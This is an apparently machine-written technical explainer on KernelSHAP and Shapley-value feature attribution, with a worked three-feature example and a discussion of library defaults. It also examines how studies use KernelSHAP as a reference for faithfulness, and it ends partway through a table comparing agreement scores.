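# KernelSHAP as a Reference Standard for Feature Attribution: Accuracy, Cost and Limits

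## Feature attribution, faithfulness and the Shapley value

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. If a lender's model predicts that an applicant will default, existing debt might get +0.3 and income −0.1, meaning that debt raised the predicted risk and income lowered it. These numbers can matter legally. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks those reasons by ranking the attributions of groups of related features.

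For a linear model, f(x) = β0 + β1·x1 + … + βd·xd, the product βi·xi is a reasonable attribution for feature i because it is the amount the feature adds to the output. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that even this rule implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. The rule also has no natural extension to tree ensembles and neural networks, which perform too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role from the parameters.

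*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP for such models. It estimates Shapley values, which come from a game-theoretic rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Researchers who propose a faster or simpler attribution method now often score it by how closely its values match KernelSHAP's, as though KernelSHAP's were correct. This works only if the KernelSHAP run closely approximates the exact Shapley values, the game that defines those values represents the model, and exact Shapley values measure faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects how the model produces its output.

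KernelSHAP needs only black-box access to a model, which means the user submits inputs and reads outputs without seeing weights, gradients or architecture. This makes it model-agnostic, so the same code can explain a neural network, a tree ensemble or a scoring service on someone else's server. However, its only information about the model comes from the outputs for inputs that KernelSHAP itself constructs.

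### From a model to a game

Chen and colleagues explain the Shapley value with a company whose profit, v(S), depends on the set S of employees who come to work. An employee's marginal contribution to S is the profit with that employee added minus the profit without them. The Shapley value averages this contribution over the groups the employee could join. In feature attribution, features replace the employees and the model's output replaces the profit. A coalition is then a subset of features that count as present while the rest count as absent.

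Computing Shapley values for a model requires a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in S are present. The model itself doesn't define this function, because it requires a complete input. The usual solution is to fill in the absent features from a background set, which is a collection of data rows. Features in S keep their values from the input being explained, the other features take their values from a background row, and v(S) is the average output over all the rows. This is called the marginal value function. A conditional value function would instead draw the absent values from their distribution given the present ones.

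With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ w(|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where w(s) = s! · (d − s − 1)! / d!

and the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, the empty one included. The weight has a plain reading. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, w(|S|) is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

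### A three-feature example

Take the model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 and explain its prediction at (1,1,1), which is 3. The background set has two rows, (0,0,0) and (0,1,0). Three features make eight coalitions:

| Present features | Output with row (0,0,0) | Output with row (0,1,0) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | f(0,0,0) = 0 | f(0,1,0) = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | f(1,0,0) = 2 | f(1,1,0) = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | f(0,1,0) = 0 | f(0,1,0) = 0 | 0 |
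| 3 | f(0,0,1) = 0 | f(0,1,1) = 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | f(1,1,0) = 2 | f(1,1,0) = 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | f(1,0,1) = 2 | f(1,1,1) = 3 | 2.5 |
| 2, 3 | f(0,1,1) = 1 | f(0,1,1) = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | f(1,1,1) = 3 | f(1,1,1) = 3 | 3 |

For d = 3 the weights are 1/3 when a feature joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when it joins one other feature and 1/3 when it joins both others. Feature 1 adds 2 in every case, so φ1 = 2. Feature 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition or to feature 1, and adds 0.5 to any coalition that contains feature 3:

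φ2 = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·0.5 + (1/3)·0.5 = 0.25

Feature 3 adds 0.5 to the empty coalition, 0.5 to feature 1, 1 to feature 2 and 1 to the pair:

φ3 = (1/3)·0.5 + (1/6)·0.5 + (1/6)·1 + (1/3)·1 = 0.75

The exact Shapley values, computed from all the coalitions for this value function and this background set, are (2, 0.25, 0.75). Features 2 and 3 have identical roles in the formula for f and the same value in the explained input, but feature 3 gets three times as much credit because of the background set. In the row (0,1,0), feature 2 already has the value 1, so making it present changes nothing.

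### The properties that single out the Shapley value

The argument for choosing the Shapley value over other ways of dividing v is that it alone meets four conditions, as Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953.

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty one, which here is the prediction minus the average prediction on the background set (3 − 0 = 3).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal attributions.
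- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two games, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two games.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch why the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Any game is a sum of elementary games, each of which has a fixed value when all the members of some group are present and zero otherwise. The table above breaks down into a value of 2 when feature 1 is present, 0.5 when feature 3 is present, and a further 0.5 when features 2 and 3 are both present. In each elementary game, the null-player condition requires that features outside the group get zero, while symmetry and efficiency require that the members share the value equally. Additivity then requires adding each feature's shares, which gives 2 for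 feature 1, 0.25 for feature 2, and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for feature 3.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. They call efficiency local accuracy, and add missingness (a feature absent from the original input gets zero attribution) and consistency (if a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays level when the model changes, its attribution must not fall). Both uniqueness results apply only once a value function v has been chosen. The conditions determine how to divide v and don't address how well v represents the model f. Two analysts who fill in absent features differently can therefore get different attributions for the same prediction, even though each has computed the unique Shapley value for their own v.

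### What faithfulness is, and what people can judge

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a text classifier with a heat map over the words. The map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions with the maps than without them. This shows that an explanation can be useful and persuasive without being faithful, since the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

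Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that blur this distinction, and its user study shows why. Lundberg and Lee told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both and 0 when the patient has neither, and asked them to divide a score of 2 between the symptoms. They gave 52 others a similar problem about prize money. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the attributions from two competing methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. But the participants had been told the rule, so the study measured how people divide credit in a system they understand, not whether an attribution tracks the workings of a model that nobody understands.

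Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues define it in terms of the model's behaviour for a particular input. The difference matters for black-box methods such as KernelSHAP, which can only address behaviour. A program that looked up the values of 2·x1 + x2·x3 in a stored table would receive the same Shapley values as one that calculated them, because the two return the same output for every input. Treating those attributions as faithful to the reasoning of both programs requires assuming that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg say underlies much of the literature.

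### Testing against a model with known workings

The most direct test of an attribution method is to apply it to a model that the tester already understands. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses three kinds of synthetic tabular data (linear, sparse nonlinear, and with interacting features) for which one can derive the correct attribution for each row. However, knowing how the data were generated is not enough, because a trained model may rely on a spurious correlation, and a faithful attribution must then show the spurious feature, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They therefore derive the correct attributions from the model itself, by cleanly removing one component of artificial data and measuring how far the output falls.

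Complete knowledge of a model does not always determine how to attribute its prediction to the features. In the three-feature example with the same background rows, the one-at-a-time removal rule gives 3 − 1 = 2 for feature 1, 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for feature 2 and 3 − 2 = 1 for feature 3. These values sum to 3.5, but the prediction is 3, and they differ from the Shapley values of (2, 0.25, 0.75). Both sets of values are consistent with f, but they treat the joint effect of features 2 and 3 differently, and the formula for f does not determine how to share that effect.

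A test with a planted answer can also favor the wrong method. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, watermarked photographs with numbers that revealed the class, then tested a dummy method that used only prior knowledge of how they had built the dataset. It ranked first on the watermarked images and last on ordinary ones.

Models trained on real data rarely come with known correct attributions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply them, since anyone who understood the model well enough to label its reasoning would not need an explanation. Testers also cannot simply mark the object in a photograph as the right answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth in real datasets ill-defined because a model may learn shortcuts that no human would expect. Removing features is also harder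 with natural data, because the removed values must be replaced, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

Linear models are the partial exception, and testers commonly treat the model's coefficients as the correct attribution. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects that this judges every row's explanation against the same attribution, although the explanations are supposed to be local. It adds that scores based only on rank and sign cannot distinguish a model with coefficients (0.99, 0.01) from one with (0.99, 0.98).

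### Testing by changing inputs

When the correct attributions are unknown, a tester can alter the input and measure how the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score drops when the tester deletes the features that the attribution ranks highest, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency measures the drop when the tester keeps only those features, and a smaller drop is better. Infidelity uses the attribution values as well as their ranking. The tester perturbs the input many times, predicts each change in output from the attributions, and averages the squared errors.

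Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, in a small variant of the worked example, the model is x1 + 2·x2·x3, explained at (1,1,1), with absent features set to zero. Deleting feature 2 lowers the output from 3 to 1, while deleting feature 1 lowers it to 2, so an explanation that names feature 2 scores better on comprehensiveness. Feature 1 alone gives an output of 1, while feature 2 alone gives 0, so an explanation that names feature 1 scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification, and that the tester must decide what the explanation is supposed to mean before choosing a test.

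Deletion has the filler problem too, because the output may drop simply because the altered input is unlike the model's training data, regardless of how important the missing feature is. One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to train a new model on the altered data. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by perturbing 70% of the pixels in each image in two ways that both wiped out the central object. Retrained models reached 66% accuracy under one scheme and 88% under the other. The second scheme had also altered a patch near the edge whose position depended on the class, and the retrained model had learned to use that position.

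### Testing by agreement with a reference

The remaining option is to choose one attribution as the reference and score the others by how well they agree with it. Rawal and colleagues list the usual scores, including the fraction of top-ranked features that two attributions share, the fraction with matching signs, and Spearman's rank correlation between the two orderings. Each score gives one number per prediction and can be used on any real model, provided that a reference attribution is available.

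KernelSHAP can supply a reference attribution for any model that can be queried. It evaluates the value function v on a sample of coalitions (subsets of features) and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values, so the tester doesn't need a planted answer or a human label. The method is also appealing because the uniqueness theorem makes its output look like the only correct way to divide the prediction among the features.

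An agreement score also depends on how much of the attribution it uses. In the three-feature example, the one-at-a-time removal values (2, 0.5, 1) put the features in the same order as the Shapley values (2, 0.25, 0.75). Their rank correlation is therefore 1, although the removal rule gives feature 2 twice the credit that the Shapley value does. A high score of any kind means that the attribution is close to the reference, so it is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the reference is faithful.

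## How KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression

The Shapley formula requires the value of v for every coalition, which means 8 values for three features and more than a billion for thirty. KernelSHAP can avoid computing them all by fitting its weighted regression to a sample of coalitions, which gives an estimate of the Shapley values. The regression returns the exact values when it is fitted to all the coalitions.

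### A linear fit to the coalition values

The simplest description of a game v gives each feature a fixed amount that it adds to any coalition it joins:

u(S) = φ0 + Σ φi, summed over the features i in S

Most models contain interactions, so no set of amounts reproduces v(S) for every coalition. Least squares picks the amounts that minimise the total squared error,

Σ k(S) · [v(S) − u(S)]²

where the sum runs over all coalitions and k(S) is the weight on coalition S. The answer depends on the weights. The amounts φ1, …, φd equal the Shapley values when

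k(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d,|S|) · |S| · (d − |S|))

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d,|S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee call this function the Shapley kernel, and KernelSHAP is named after it.

For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must match v exactly at both. This fixes φ0 at v(∅) and forces the attributions to satisfy efficiency. Software can impose these conditions directly or replace the infinite weights with a large constant. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) suggests one million.

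Aas and colleagues credit the regression result to a 1988 paper on cooperative games by Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau, and then to Lundberg and Lee. In a footnote to their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that they came across the earlier version while preparing their manuscript. Their contribution was to apply the result to model predictions and use it to estimate Shapley values from a sample.

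With four features, a coalition of one has weight 3/(4·1·3) = 1/4, a coalition of two has 3/(6·2·2) = 1/8, and a coalition of three has 3/(4·3·1) = 1/4. Very small and very large coalitions weigh more than those in the middle, and the contrast grows quickly with d. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has weight 1/10, while a coalition of five has weight 1/700. The smallest and largest coalitions are also the easiest to interpret, since a coalition of one isolates the effect of a single feature and a coalition that lacks one feature gives the effect of removing it.

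### Solving the three-feature example

The previous section's example used the model 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1,1,1), where the prediction is 3 and the average prediction over the background set is 0. With d = 3, the kernel gives the same weight, 1/3, to all six coalitions except the empty and full ones. KernelSHAP therefore minimises the unweighted sum of six squared errors, subject to φ1 + φ2 + φ3 = 3.

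The constraint makes this easy to do by hand. Take the coalition {1, 2}, whose value is 2. The fitted value is φ1 + φ2, which equals 3 − φ3, so the error is zero when φ3 = 1. That is the amount feature 3 adds when it joins last. Every two-feature coalition becomes a condition on the missing feature in the same way, which leaves two targets for each attribution:

| Feature | Amount it adds to the empty coalition | Amount it adds when it joins last | Best fit |
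|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.75 |

For each feature, the sum of squared errors is smallest at the midpoint between its two targets. The three midpoints sum to 3, as the constraint requires, so the solution is (2, 0.25, 0.75), the same as the exact Shapley values. In other games the midpoints can have the wrong sum, and the constraint then shifts all three by the same amount. For instance, if the output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, each midpoint is 1/2, and the constraint lowers it to 1/3.

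The fitted additive model still differs from v by 0.25 on four of the six coalitions, because no additive model can represent the product x2·x3. For example, it gives 0.75 for feature 3 alone, where v is 0.5, and 2.25 for features 1 and 2 together, where v is 2. Exact Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive model that best fits v under these weights, but that model can still fit v poorly.

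### Why these weights give the Shapley values

One way to see why the result holds is to compare two features, i and j. At the best fit, moving a little credit from i to j can't reduce the total error. This means that the weighted errors over the coalitions containing i have the same sum as those over the coalitions containing j. Coalitions containing both features appear in both sums and cancel. The rest form pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither feature. Solving for the difference in credit gives

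φi − φj = a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over every such T

There are C(d − 2,|T|) groups T of a given size, and each pair has the kernel weight for size |T| + 1. The product of these two numbers is 1/d for every size, so every size of T has the same total influence on the comparison. Medium-sized coalitions are much more numerous than small or large ones, so the kernel gives each of them less weight.

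Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i produces the same average. The difference between any two features' regression coefficients therefore equals the difference between their Shapley values. The coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same sum, by efficiency, so they are equal. In the worked example, replacing feature 2 with feature 3 raises v by 0.5 when no other feature is present and by 0.5 when feature 1 is present. The average is 0.5, which matches 0.75 − 0.25.

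Van Batenburg's (2025) bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a full proof of the regression result by another method. The proof uses the efficiency constraint to eliminate one coefficient, solves the remaining equations and collects the multiplier on each v(S). Van Batenburg considers Lundberg and Lee's own proof incomplete and gives a counterexample to their uniqueness theorem, showing that its three conditions are not enough without symmetry. Neither problem changes what KernelSHAP computes, because the regression result is true and the uniqueness theorem holds once symmetry is added.

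### How the kernel differs from LIME's weights

Like KernelSHAP, LIME fits a weighted linear model to a model's outputs on altered inputs. It gives more weight to altered inputs closer to the original and can penalise complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose these settings heuristically and that the resulting coefficients are not Shapley values.

In the worked example, suppose each absent feature halves a coalition's weight, which is the kind of rule LIME uses, and the fit doesn't have to match the model's prediction for the full coalition. The best fit then has an intercept of −0.22 and coefficients of 2, 0.33 and 0.83. Together they add up to 2.94, but the model's prediction is 3, so the explanation doesn't account for the whole prediction.

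This is a failure only if the goal is to divide up the difference between a prediction and the overall average. Aas and colleagues argue that the two methods explain different things, and give the example of the predicted probability that a person will crash their car. Shapley values explain how this probability differs from the average over everyone with a driving licence, whereas LIME explains how it differs from the average over people similar to that person. LIME and KernelSHAP can therefore give different results without either being wrong, because they compare the prediction with different averages.

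### The algorithm step by step

KernelSHAP takes a model f, an input x with d features, a background set of n rows and a budget of m coalitions. In its basic form, it works as follows.

1. Call the model on x and on every background row. The first output is the value of the full coalition, and the average of the others is v(∅).
2. Draw m coalitions, excluding the empty and the full one. To draw a coalition, pick its size s with probability proportional to (d − 1)/(s·(d − s)), then pick s features at random. With four features, the sizes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.
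3. For each coalition, copy the background set and overwrite the features in the coalition with their values from x. The other features keep their background values.
4. Call the model on the n rows of each copy and average the outputs to get v(S).
5. Fit the linear model to the m values by least squares, subject to efficiency, and return its coefficients.

The two-stage draw in step 2, which Olsen and Jullum (2024) describe in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, selects each coalition with probability proportional to its kernel weight, without listing all 2^d coalitions. The regression in step 5 must therefore count every draw equally, including repeated draws of the same coalition, because applying the kernel again would use the weights twice.

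Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give the solution to step 5 as a formula. Write each drawn coalition as a column z of zeros and ones, with a one for each present feature. Let Â be the average of z·zᵀ over the m draws, and let b̂ be the average of z·[v(z) − v(∅)]. The entry of Â for features i and j is the share of draws that contain both. If Δ is the prediction minus v(∅), and **1** is a column of d ones, the estimate is

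φ̂ = Â⁻¹ · [b̂ − **1** · (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹b̂ − Δ) / (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹**1**)]

The product Â⁻¹b̂ is the ordinary least-squares solution without the efficiency constraint, and the rest of the formula adjusts it so that the values sum to the required total. In the worked example, with each of the six coalitions included once, Â has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere, and b̂ is (1.083, 0.5, 0.667). The unconstrained solution is (1.9, 0.15, 0.65), which sums to 2.7. The correction adds 0.1 to each value to bring the sum to 3, giving (2, 0.25, 0.75).

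Because of this correction, every run satisfies efficiency, however few coalitions it uses. For instance, a run on the same example that draws only {2}, {3} and {1, 2} returns (2.25, 0, 0.75), which sums to the correct total of 3 but gives feature 2 no credit. Checking that the attributions add up to the right total therefore reveals nothing about sampling error. Covert and Lee prove that the estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of draws grows, but the 2017 method includes no guidance on how many draws are enough.

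Aas and colleagues divide KernelSHAP into two procedures, one for estimating Shapley values from v and one for estimating v itself. Steps 3 and 4 estimate v using the marginal value function, but the regression works just as well with any other value function. Olsen and Jullum, for instance, mainly use it with conditional value functions. A larger budget therefore brings the estimate closer to the Shapley values of the game set up in steps 3 and 4, but it can't correct a game that represents the model badly.

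The separation also saves work when explaining many predictions. Everything in the formula except b̂ and Δ depends only on the sampled coalitions. Aas and colleagues note that the matrix calculations need doing only once if all the predictions share the same coalitions. Each prediction still needs its own model calls, because v changes with x.

### The 2017 efficiency test

Lundberg and Lee used two decision trees to test how many model evaluations the regression needs. One tree used all 10 of its input features, and the other used only 3 of 100. For a single input to each tree, they tracked one feature's attribution as the number of evaluations grew. They repeated the estimate 200 times at each number of evaluations and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. They compared KernelSHAP with LIME's open-source code and with Shapley sampling, an older method that estimates each feature's average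 marginal contribution separately.

KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates than Shapley sampling with fewer evaluations, and LIME's values sometimes differed considerably from the Shapley values. Olsen and Jullum point out that the regression uses every computed v(S) to estimate every feature's attribution, while methods that sample orderings use only some of the values for each feature. This may explain KernelSHAP's advantage over Shapley sampling.

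However, the test covers only one feature of one input to each of two trees. The version of KernelSHAP that Lundberg and Lee plotted also included a debiased lasso. A lasso is a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero, and debiasing refits the remaining coefficients without the penalty. This suits a tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features, because the exact Shapley values of those features are zero. The test doesn't show how the lasso performs when a model's prediction depends on a hundred features. It also took the Shapley values as the right answer, so it provides evidence about how well KernelSHAP estimates them but not about whether they are faithful to the model.

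Lundberg and Lee ran KernelSHAP with a much larger sample, 50,000, to explain how a neural network classified 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. If each of the 784 pixels counts as a feature, today's software uses 3,616 samples by default.

### Budget and background defaults in current software

The 2017 paper leaves out much of the detail needed to implement the method. Aas and colleagues say that they learned most of what they knew about the approximation through personal communication with Lundberg, and *RelShap* (2026) describes the sampling procedure from the code. KernelSHAP usually means the implementation in the SHAP library, the Python package that accompanied the paper. A researcher who runs it with default settings relies on choices that the paper doesn't specify and that have since changed.

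The SHAP library's documentation gives the default budget as 2d + 2,048 model re-evaluations for d features. Each re-evaluation covers the whole background set. *RelShap* explains that the code enumerates every coalition instead of sampling when the budget is large enough. With 11 features, there are 2,046 coalitions between the empty and the full one, so the default budget of 2,070 covers them all. With 12 features, there are 4,094 coalitions and the budget is 2,072, so the code has to sample.

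Olsen and Jullum describe how the library includes all the smallest and largest coalitions that the budget allows and samples the rest in pairs, each coalition together with its complement. With 100 features, the default budget is 2,248 evaluations. This covers all 200 coalitions of size 1 or 99 but not the 9,900 of size 2 or 98, so the remaining 2,048 evaluations go to a sample of coalitions of sizes 2 to 98.

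The SHAP library requires the user to supply a background set. Its documentation recommends the whole training set for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference row or a summary from k-means, an algorithm that replaces the data with a few cluster centres. A large background set triggers a warning that suggests sampling or summarising it, as in an example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* that uses 455 background rows from a breast-cancer dataset. That dataset has 30 features, so the default budget would require 2,108 × 455, or about 959,000, model outputs to explain one patient.

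Other packages work differently. The R package *kernelshap* uses 200 background rows by default and computes exact values for up to 8 features. With more features, it calculates part of the answer exactly and samples the rest in rounds.

### What a ten-feature limit does to an attribution

Of KernelSHAP's default settings, feature selection has the greatest effect on large problems. Until version 0.47.0, the SHAP library's default was "auto", which selected features with a lasso if the run had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions and kept every feature otherwise. The lasso step chose the number of features by the Akaike information criterion, which trades off fit against the number of coefficients. With the default budget, selection applied to problems with 14 or more features.

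The default is now "num_features(10)", which keeps only the top ten features. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47.0 to 5 March 2025 and don't list the new default among its breaking changes. A 2024 study and a 2026 study that both report using KernelSHAP with default settings may therefore have used quite different references. The documentation mentions no exception for small problems, so KernelSHAP can drop one of an 11-feature model's features even though the budget covers all the model's coalitions.

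The limit may do little harm if a model relies on only a few inputs, and it does the most harm when many features each contribute a small amount. Suppose a model adds up 200 features and, for the input being explained, each one raises the prediction by 0.05 above the average. The exact Shapley values are then 0.05 each and sum to 10. The default run gives at most ten features a non-zero value. Since the library still makes each explanation sum to the prediction minus the average, those ten values must sum to 10. They average 1 each, which is 20 times the correct value, and the other 190 features get zero.

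This output violates the symmetry condition. Readers may also misread its zeros, which mean only that the lasso didn't select a feature, not that the feature adds nothing.

Scoring other methods against this run would give misleading results. A method that returned the exact values would match the reference's sign on only 10 of the 200 features, or 5%. If the score were the overlap between the top 20 features, half of the reference's top 20 would depend on how the code ordered the features with zero values. A method that kept only the same ten features would get a perfect score.

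The setting also varies between implementations. The version of KernelSHAP in RAPIDS, NVIDIA's collection of GPU libraries, has the same default budget as the SHAP library but still uses "auto" for feature selection. A tester who wants values for all the features can set the limit to d in the SHAP library. The regression must then estimate hundreds of coefficients from the same few thousand coalitions, so the estimates will be noisier unless the tester also raises the budget.

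## Why KernelSHAP is used as a reference for faithfulness

Researchers compare attributions with KernelSHAP's for two purposes. Some have built a faster estimator of Shapley values and measure its error against a long KernelSHAP run, because the exact values would take too long to compute. Others treat agreement with KernelSHAP as evidence that an attribution method is faithful to the model.

Measuring an estimator's error against KernelSHAP requires much weaker assumptions than testing its faithfulness. The KernelSHAP run must be accurate enough and use the same value function as the estimator. Whether Shapley values are a good explanation doesn't matter, because the estimator is only meant to approximate them. A faithfulness test also requires that Shapley values explain the model correctly.

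### Standing in for the exact values

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to output Shapley value estimates directly. They tested it on datasets with between 12 and 96 features, covering census records, a bank's marketing data, news articles and company bankruptcies. They used KernelSHAP, run to convergence, as the reference. They scored each method by its ℓ2 distance from the reference (the square root of the summed squared differences) and in some tests by its ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences).

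In most of these tests, Jethani and colleagues used a surrogate instead of a background set. The surrogate is a second network trained to predict the model's output when some features are missing. It approximates the conditional value function and needs only one call per coalition. On the marketing data, they repeated the comparison with the marginal value function, and again with each absent feature set to its mean or most common value. They also tested KernelSHAP as a competing method by scoring short runs of it against the long one. On three of the datasets, it took 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the trained network's accuracy.

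A reference with some error can still show which of two estimators is more accurate, if that error is small enough. By the triangle inequality, an estimate's distance from the reference differs from its distance to the exact values by at most the reference's error. Suppose two estimators are 0.02 and 0.05 from the reference. If the reference's error is 0.001, the first is certainly closer to the exact values. If the error is 0.03, the second could be closer.

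The quality of the reference can vary within one study. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses a reference budget of 1,024 coalitions on four datasets. This covers every coalition for the three datasets with at most ten features, but German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so its reference is approximate. The paper also reports that, for neural networks, some sampled and reference attributions from separate runs have different totals after the base value is added. Both totals should equal the model's prediction, so a mismatch suggests that the two runs explained different outputs and that the gap between their attributions is not purely sampling error. A tester can check for this by comparing the totals before scoring the attributions.

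Other estimators can also stand in for exact Shapley values. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains models of physical systems, where the features are points on a grid. It uses exact Shapley values as the reference for grids of up to 16 points. For larger grids, it usually uses RegressionMSR, an estimator newer than KernelSHAP, with 300,000 evaluations. Absent points are mostly set to zero, and the scores include Pearson correlation and a normalised root-mean-square error.

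KernelSHAP is one of the methods compared in this test, and it uses two evaluations per grid point, with a minimum of 1,024. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, its median correlation with the reference was 0.999 with 64 grid points but 0.05 with 1,024. With that many evaluations, KernelSHAP would have been useless as a reference for the largest grid.

### Agreement as evidence of faithfulness

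*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes KernelSHAP as "widely used as a reference standard when assessing attribution faithfulness". The paper tests ShapPFN, a neural network for tabular data that produces attributions along with its predictions. ShapPFN's attributions agreed closely with KernelSHAP's (R² of 0.963, Spearman correlation of 0.954). The comparison covers only datasets with few features because KernelSHAP was too slow for the rest. Even on these datasets, KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average, versus 0.06 for ShapPFN.

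When the researchers trained ShapPFN without the SHAP loss, R² fell to 0.179. They conclude that this loss is essential for faithful explanations, but the experiment only supports the conclusion that it is essential for matching KernelSHAP. Since ShapPFN aims to produce Shapley values, matching KernelSHAP is a good test of its accuracy as an estimator. Whether accurate estimates are also faithful explanations needs a separate argument.

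*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) transfers the ability to produce explanations to image classifiers that previously only made predictions. Its target attributions, which it calls the ground truth, come from KernelSHAP with 500 perturbations of each image. The paper scores agreement with these attributions separately from faithfulness, which it treats as whether the highlighted image patches matter for the model's own predictions.

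The classifiers' own explanations matched or beat KernelSHAP explanations of the same classifiers on the faithfulness metrics in 36 of 40 comparisons. No explanation could beat KernelSHAP's if those were the standard of faithfulness, so either 500 perturbations left substantial sampling error or the metrics measure something other than closeness to Shapley values. KernelSHAP attributions for a separate model also beat random attributions on every metric, so beating random attributions is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to a particular model.

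In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) avoid the sampling problem by drawing features from known distributions, so they can compute the conditional value function without estimating it from data. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, includes a score called GT-Shapley, which is the Pearson correlation between an attribution and the ground-truth Shapley values. These ground-truth values are computed without KernelSHAP or a background set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features.

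Liu and colleagues used GT-Shapley to score methods that estimate Shapley values and methods that don't. On one neural network, a version of SHAP designed for dependent features scored 0.93, ordinary SHAP 0.81 and LIME 0.71. MAPLE, L2X and breakDown, which have other aims, scored 0.53, −0.01 and −0.13. But MAPLE had the best infidelity score, and breakDown came first on monotonicity, which is measured by adding features in order of attributed importance and tracking the changes in output.

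Their guide to choosing metrics recommends GT-Shapley for comparing methods meant to approximate Shapley values. On that reading, breakDown's low score shows that it computes something different from Shapley values, not necessarily that it misrepresents the model.

### What the agreement scores measure

The three-feature example showed that rank correlation can miss errors in the attribution values, so the table adds scores that use the values themselves or their overall pattern. It compares four attributions with the exact Shapley values of (2, 0.25, 0.75). R² is 1 minus the summed squared error divided by the summed squared deviation of the reference values from their mean, so it can be negative.

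| Attribution | ℓ2 distance | R² | Pearson | Cosine | Spearman | Top two shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal: (2, 0.5, 1) | 0.35 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Every value doubled: (4, 0.5, 1.5) | 2.15 | −1.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 added to every value: (3, 1.25, 1.75) | 1.73 | −0.85 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Features 2 and 3 swapped: (2, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |

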